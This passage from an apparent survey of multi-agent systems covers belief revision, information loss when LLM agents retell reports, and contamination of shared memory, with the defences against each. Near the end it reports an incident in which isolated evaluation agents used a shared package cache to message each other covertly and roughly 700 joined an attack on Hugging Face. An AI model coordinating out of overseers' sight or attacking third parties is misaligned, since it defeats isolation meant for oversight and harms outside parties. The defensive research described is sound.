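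For example, suppose a robot concludes from "room 1 is dirty" that its dust bag will fill up, but then withdraws "room 1 is dirty". Under the coherence approach, it still expects a full bag. Under reason-maintenance, it drops that expectation too, unless it has another reason for it, such as a reading from a sensor in the bag.

The program can withdraw beliefs. It records the reasons for beliefs as "justifications", each of which consists of a belief and a list of the beliefs from which the agent derived it.

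1. It deletes every justification whose list contains the belief. Conclusions that still have another justification survive.
2. It makes sure that the agent can't derive the belief again. For each justification of the belief, it withdraws the item on the list that the agent would give up most readily.
3. It removes the belief itself.
4. Some conclusions may now have no justification left. By coherence, the program gives them a new one with an empty list, so they stay. By reason-maintenance, it withdraws them in the same way.

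Reason-maintenance is usually the better response to a false report, because conclusions drawn from the report have lost their basis, but it can delete a large part of an agent's world model. Neither method determines which of two contradictory beliefs is true, so the programmer has to supply a rule for choosing. Preferring the newer report would have worked for the vacuum cleaners but not for tunnel 7, where the newer report was wrong.

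Larsen acknowledges serious practical limits. The program can build correct justifications only if a plan's conditions are a list of beliefs joined by "and", and it has no settled way to treat conclusions that come from general rules. Larsen also considers paraconsistent logic, which lets an agent reason with a contradiction without concluding that every statement is true. Jason already behaves a little like this. A robot that believes room 1 is both dirty and clean doesn't conclude anything about room 3 from that. But it may clean room 1 unnecessarily, and it never notices the contradiction.

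Revision is harder with messages because agents often send conclusions without the reasons for them. Suppose robot 1 concludes from the flood that the team will finish late, and tells robot 5 only "we will finish late". When the correction about tunnel 7 arrives, robot 5 cannot connect it with the delay. Robot 1 must either send its reasons with its conclusions or remember whom it told. A common store can hold the whole team's conclusions and justifications, so one withdrawal can reach every conclusion that depends on it, provided agents recorded those conclusions in the store.

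### Reports that change in the retelling

Language model agents mostly report in ordinary language, so a report can change each time an agent passes it on. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that messages can gradually change in meaning over several rounds without an obvious error at any step.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and had to share "the important parts" with the next. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The main names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared early. For example, the article reported an argument by a councilman who had voted against the project that its budget was likely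 to increase. An agent that receives this claim without the hedge or the councilman's name can't judge how far to trust it. People rated texts from the ends of such chains as more credible than the originals.

The agents had been told to pass on the important parts, which encouraged them to leave things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told agents to repeat everything. Each message contained twelve facts about a task, such as its owner and deadline, and passed through six agents. At least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived in every message format with DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, compared with between 61 and 82 per cent with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller one.

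The format mattered only for the small model. When told to write prose that kept every name and number, it kept 96 per cent of the facts after the first step and 82 per cent after all six. When it had to fill in a fixed set of fields, it kept 80 per cent after the first step and about 75 per cent after all six.

Zeng also planted an error by replacing the task owner's name with a wrong one after the third agent. With the small model, the wrong name was still in the message after the sixth agent in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often when nobody had changed it. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts. A faithful relay therefore preserves mistakes as well as facts. The agents could not have corrected this one, because nothing else in the message identified the real owner.

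The instructions may explain much of the difference between these two experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a rumour study that had told its 15 agents to transmit information as accurately as possible. The researchers repeated the study with and without that instruction and concluded that the instruction had produced the high accuracy. Designers should therefore ask for complete and exact copies, but retelling is still riskier than letting every agent read the original. If each retelling has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a fact, the fact has a 74 per cent chance of surviving six retellings. An agent that reads the original, in a store or attached to the message, takes that risk only once. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that errors grew less from one agent to the next when the agents retained more of the intermediate information.

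### How often do agents misunderstand each other?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures. It introduces MAST, a classification of 14 ways in which teams of language model agents fail, and applies it to 1,642 records of runs in seven software frameworks. Six of the 14 describe misalignment between agents and together account for about 32 per cent of the failures. An earlier version of the study reported more than a third.

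| Type of misalignment between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.2 per cent |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4 per cent |
| An agent doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8 per cent |
| An agent restarts the conversation | 2.2 per cent |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9 per cent |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8 per cent |

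The 32 per cent is a poor measure of how often false reports cause failures, because none of the six types specifically covers false reports. The largest type can occur within a single agent, and agents withholding or ignoring information account for less than 3 per cent. A better channel alone won't prevent every failure, because agents often misuse the information that reaches them. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that even when messages arrive, agents often fail to combine what each of them knows.

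### Errors in a shared memory

Many language model agents save facts in an external memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) calls the build-up of invented facts in such a memory "memory contamination". The errors compound because an agent that reads a false fact may base new entries on it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes how agents assume their memory is accurate without checking it.

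When several agents share a memory, one bad entry can affect all of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that harmful text planted by attackers spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. It also describes "memory contagion", in which biased evaluations of past work stay in memory and influence agents that later use that memory. In the contagion experiment, no level of contamination was low enough to be safe, even with an ideal procedure for consolidating the memory.

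Messages can also spread false information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that contamination can travel through messages, through shared memories, and through data that agents pass to their tools or write into shared files. Closing only one of these routes leaves a team exposed to contamination through the others.

### Agents that didn't know they were sharing

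Agents can even take up one another's reports without knowing that other agents are present. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and access to a common store. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

Two of the four agents each had half of the information they needed to solve a problem. In one run, they had to multiply the digit sums of two numbers. One agent had only 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and the other had only 659838, whose digits add up to 39. Both could find the answer, 1,326, only if each saved its half in the store and read the other's.

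A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original system or its results. The table shows how many of the 50 GPT-6 Astra runs in each version ended with both agents giving the right answer.

| Condition | Original version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with a reminder to check the workspace again | 49 | 47 |
| Separate stores, with the reminder | 0 | 0 |
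| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 | 0 |
| Shared store that already held both halves, with the reminder | 50 | 50 |

Neither agent had the information to work out its partner's half, so the two could hardly have succeeded together without using the store. It is more surprising how readily they used it, and how much their success depended on one ordinary sentence in their instructions reminding them to check the store again before submitting. Without that reminder, the agents looked once, found the store empty and didn't return after their partner had written something.

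The models also differed greatly in how often they wrote their half down. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents almost never did, so their partners rarely had anything to find. But in 501 runs, an agent saw somebody else's entry in a list of the store's contents, and in 493 of those runs an agent went on to read one. Abrahamsson and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on a model seldom writing entries to keep its agents from sharing information.

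Agents also read wrong values from the store. In the run with 1,326, the two agents that didn't need a partner both saved their results as "eighth_term", and the second result, 77, overwrote the first, 52. When the first agent read the entry back, it recognised 77 as wrong and submitted 52, because it could work out the answer itself. The agents that needed a partner's half couldn't check it this way. The study didn't plant false values, but an agent that reads nearly everything it finds would probably have used those too.

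With different wording in the rebuilt version, another model, GPT-5 nano, seemed to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, but none of the 50 ended in joint success. In most cases, one agent saved a value under a vague name such as "calc" or "temp", another agent overwrote it, and the first agent then read the wrong value. The entries didn't record who wrote them, so the first agent couldn't see that the value wasn't its own.

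Abrahamsson and colleagues advise designers to treat any shared cache, folder or memory as a communication channel. They recommend separate stores for agents that aren't meant to share. Agents that are meant to share should have their own sets of names within the store, and the system should log who wrote each entry. They also describe a case outside the laboratory from July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation environments, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

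### Weighing the defences

Recording each entry's author lets agents recognise an echo, avoid reading somebody else's value as their own, and review everything from a source that has proved unreliable. The software should attach the author's name, because language models tend to drop attributions when they retell a text. But an author label doesn't reveal that an entry is false, so the wrong owner's name in Zeng's experiment would have survived just as well with one.

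Versioning lets a shared store correct an entry without losing its history. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that marks outdated entries as inactive and records where each entry came from. If the store also logs which agents read each version, it can alert those that read a false one, which solves the problem of robot 5 on its detour. But the newer version can be the mistaken one, so the store should keep the old entry in case an agent needs to restore it.

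Access rights can limit how far an error spreads by restricting which agents can write to a part of the store and which can read it. The same restrictions can also block corrections. If robot 2 can't change entries about tunnels, it can't remove a report of flooding in tunnel 7 even after finding the tunnel dry. A reasonable compromise is to let every agent add an objection but only a few change the entry itself.

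Checking a fact before it is written to shared memory can stop an error before other agents read it. *ConsistencyGate* stores a fact only if it passes a test of the model's self-consistency. With one model, Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced contamination by 31.8 and 26.6 per cent in two tests based on real conversations. The check also rejected some true facts, mostly ones the conversation had only implied, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still pass. Evidence from outside the model is better, as when van den Oever's repaired agents counted the blocks in the dropzone instead of trusting reports. Verification can also introduce errors, however, and incorrect verification accounts for another 9.1 per cent of failures in the study by Cemri and colleagues.

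Keeping some world models separate lets a team check one against another. Suppose three agents each judge whether a tunnel is safe, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same entry in a common map, they make the same errors, so the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a common source, the vote is still wrong almost 6 per cent of the time.

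Separate memories don't guarantee independent errors when the agents run on the same language model. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that removing the agents' memory made their wording more varied but not their meaning. Adding agents didn't consistently make the meaning more varied either. A team that wants independent judgements therefore needs different evidence and probably different models. It also needs each agent to record its own observation before reading the others' findings.
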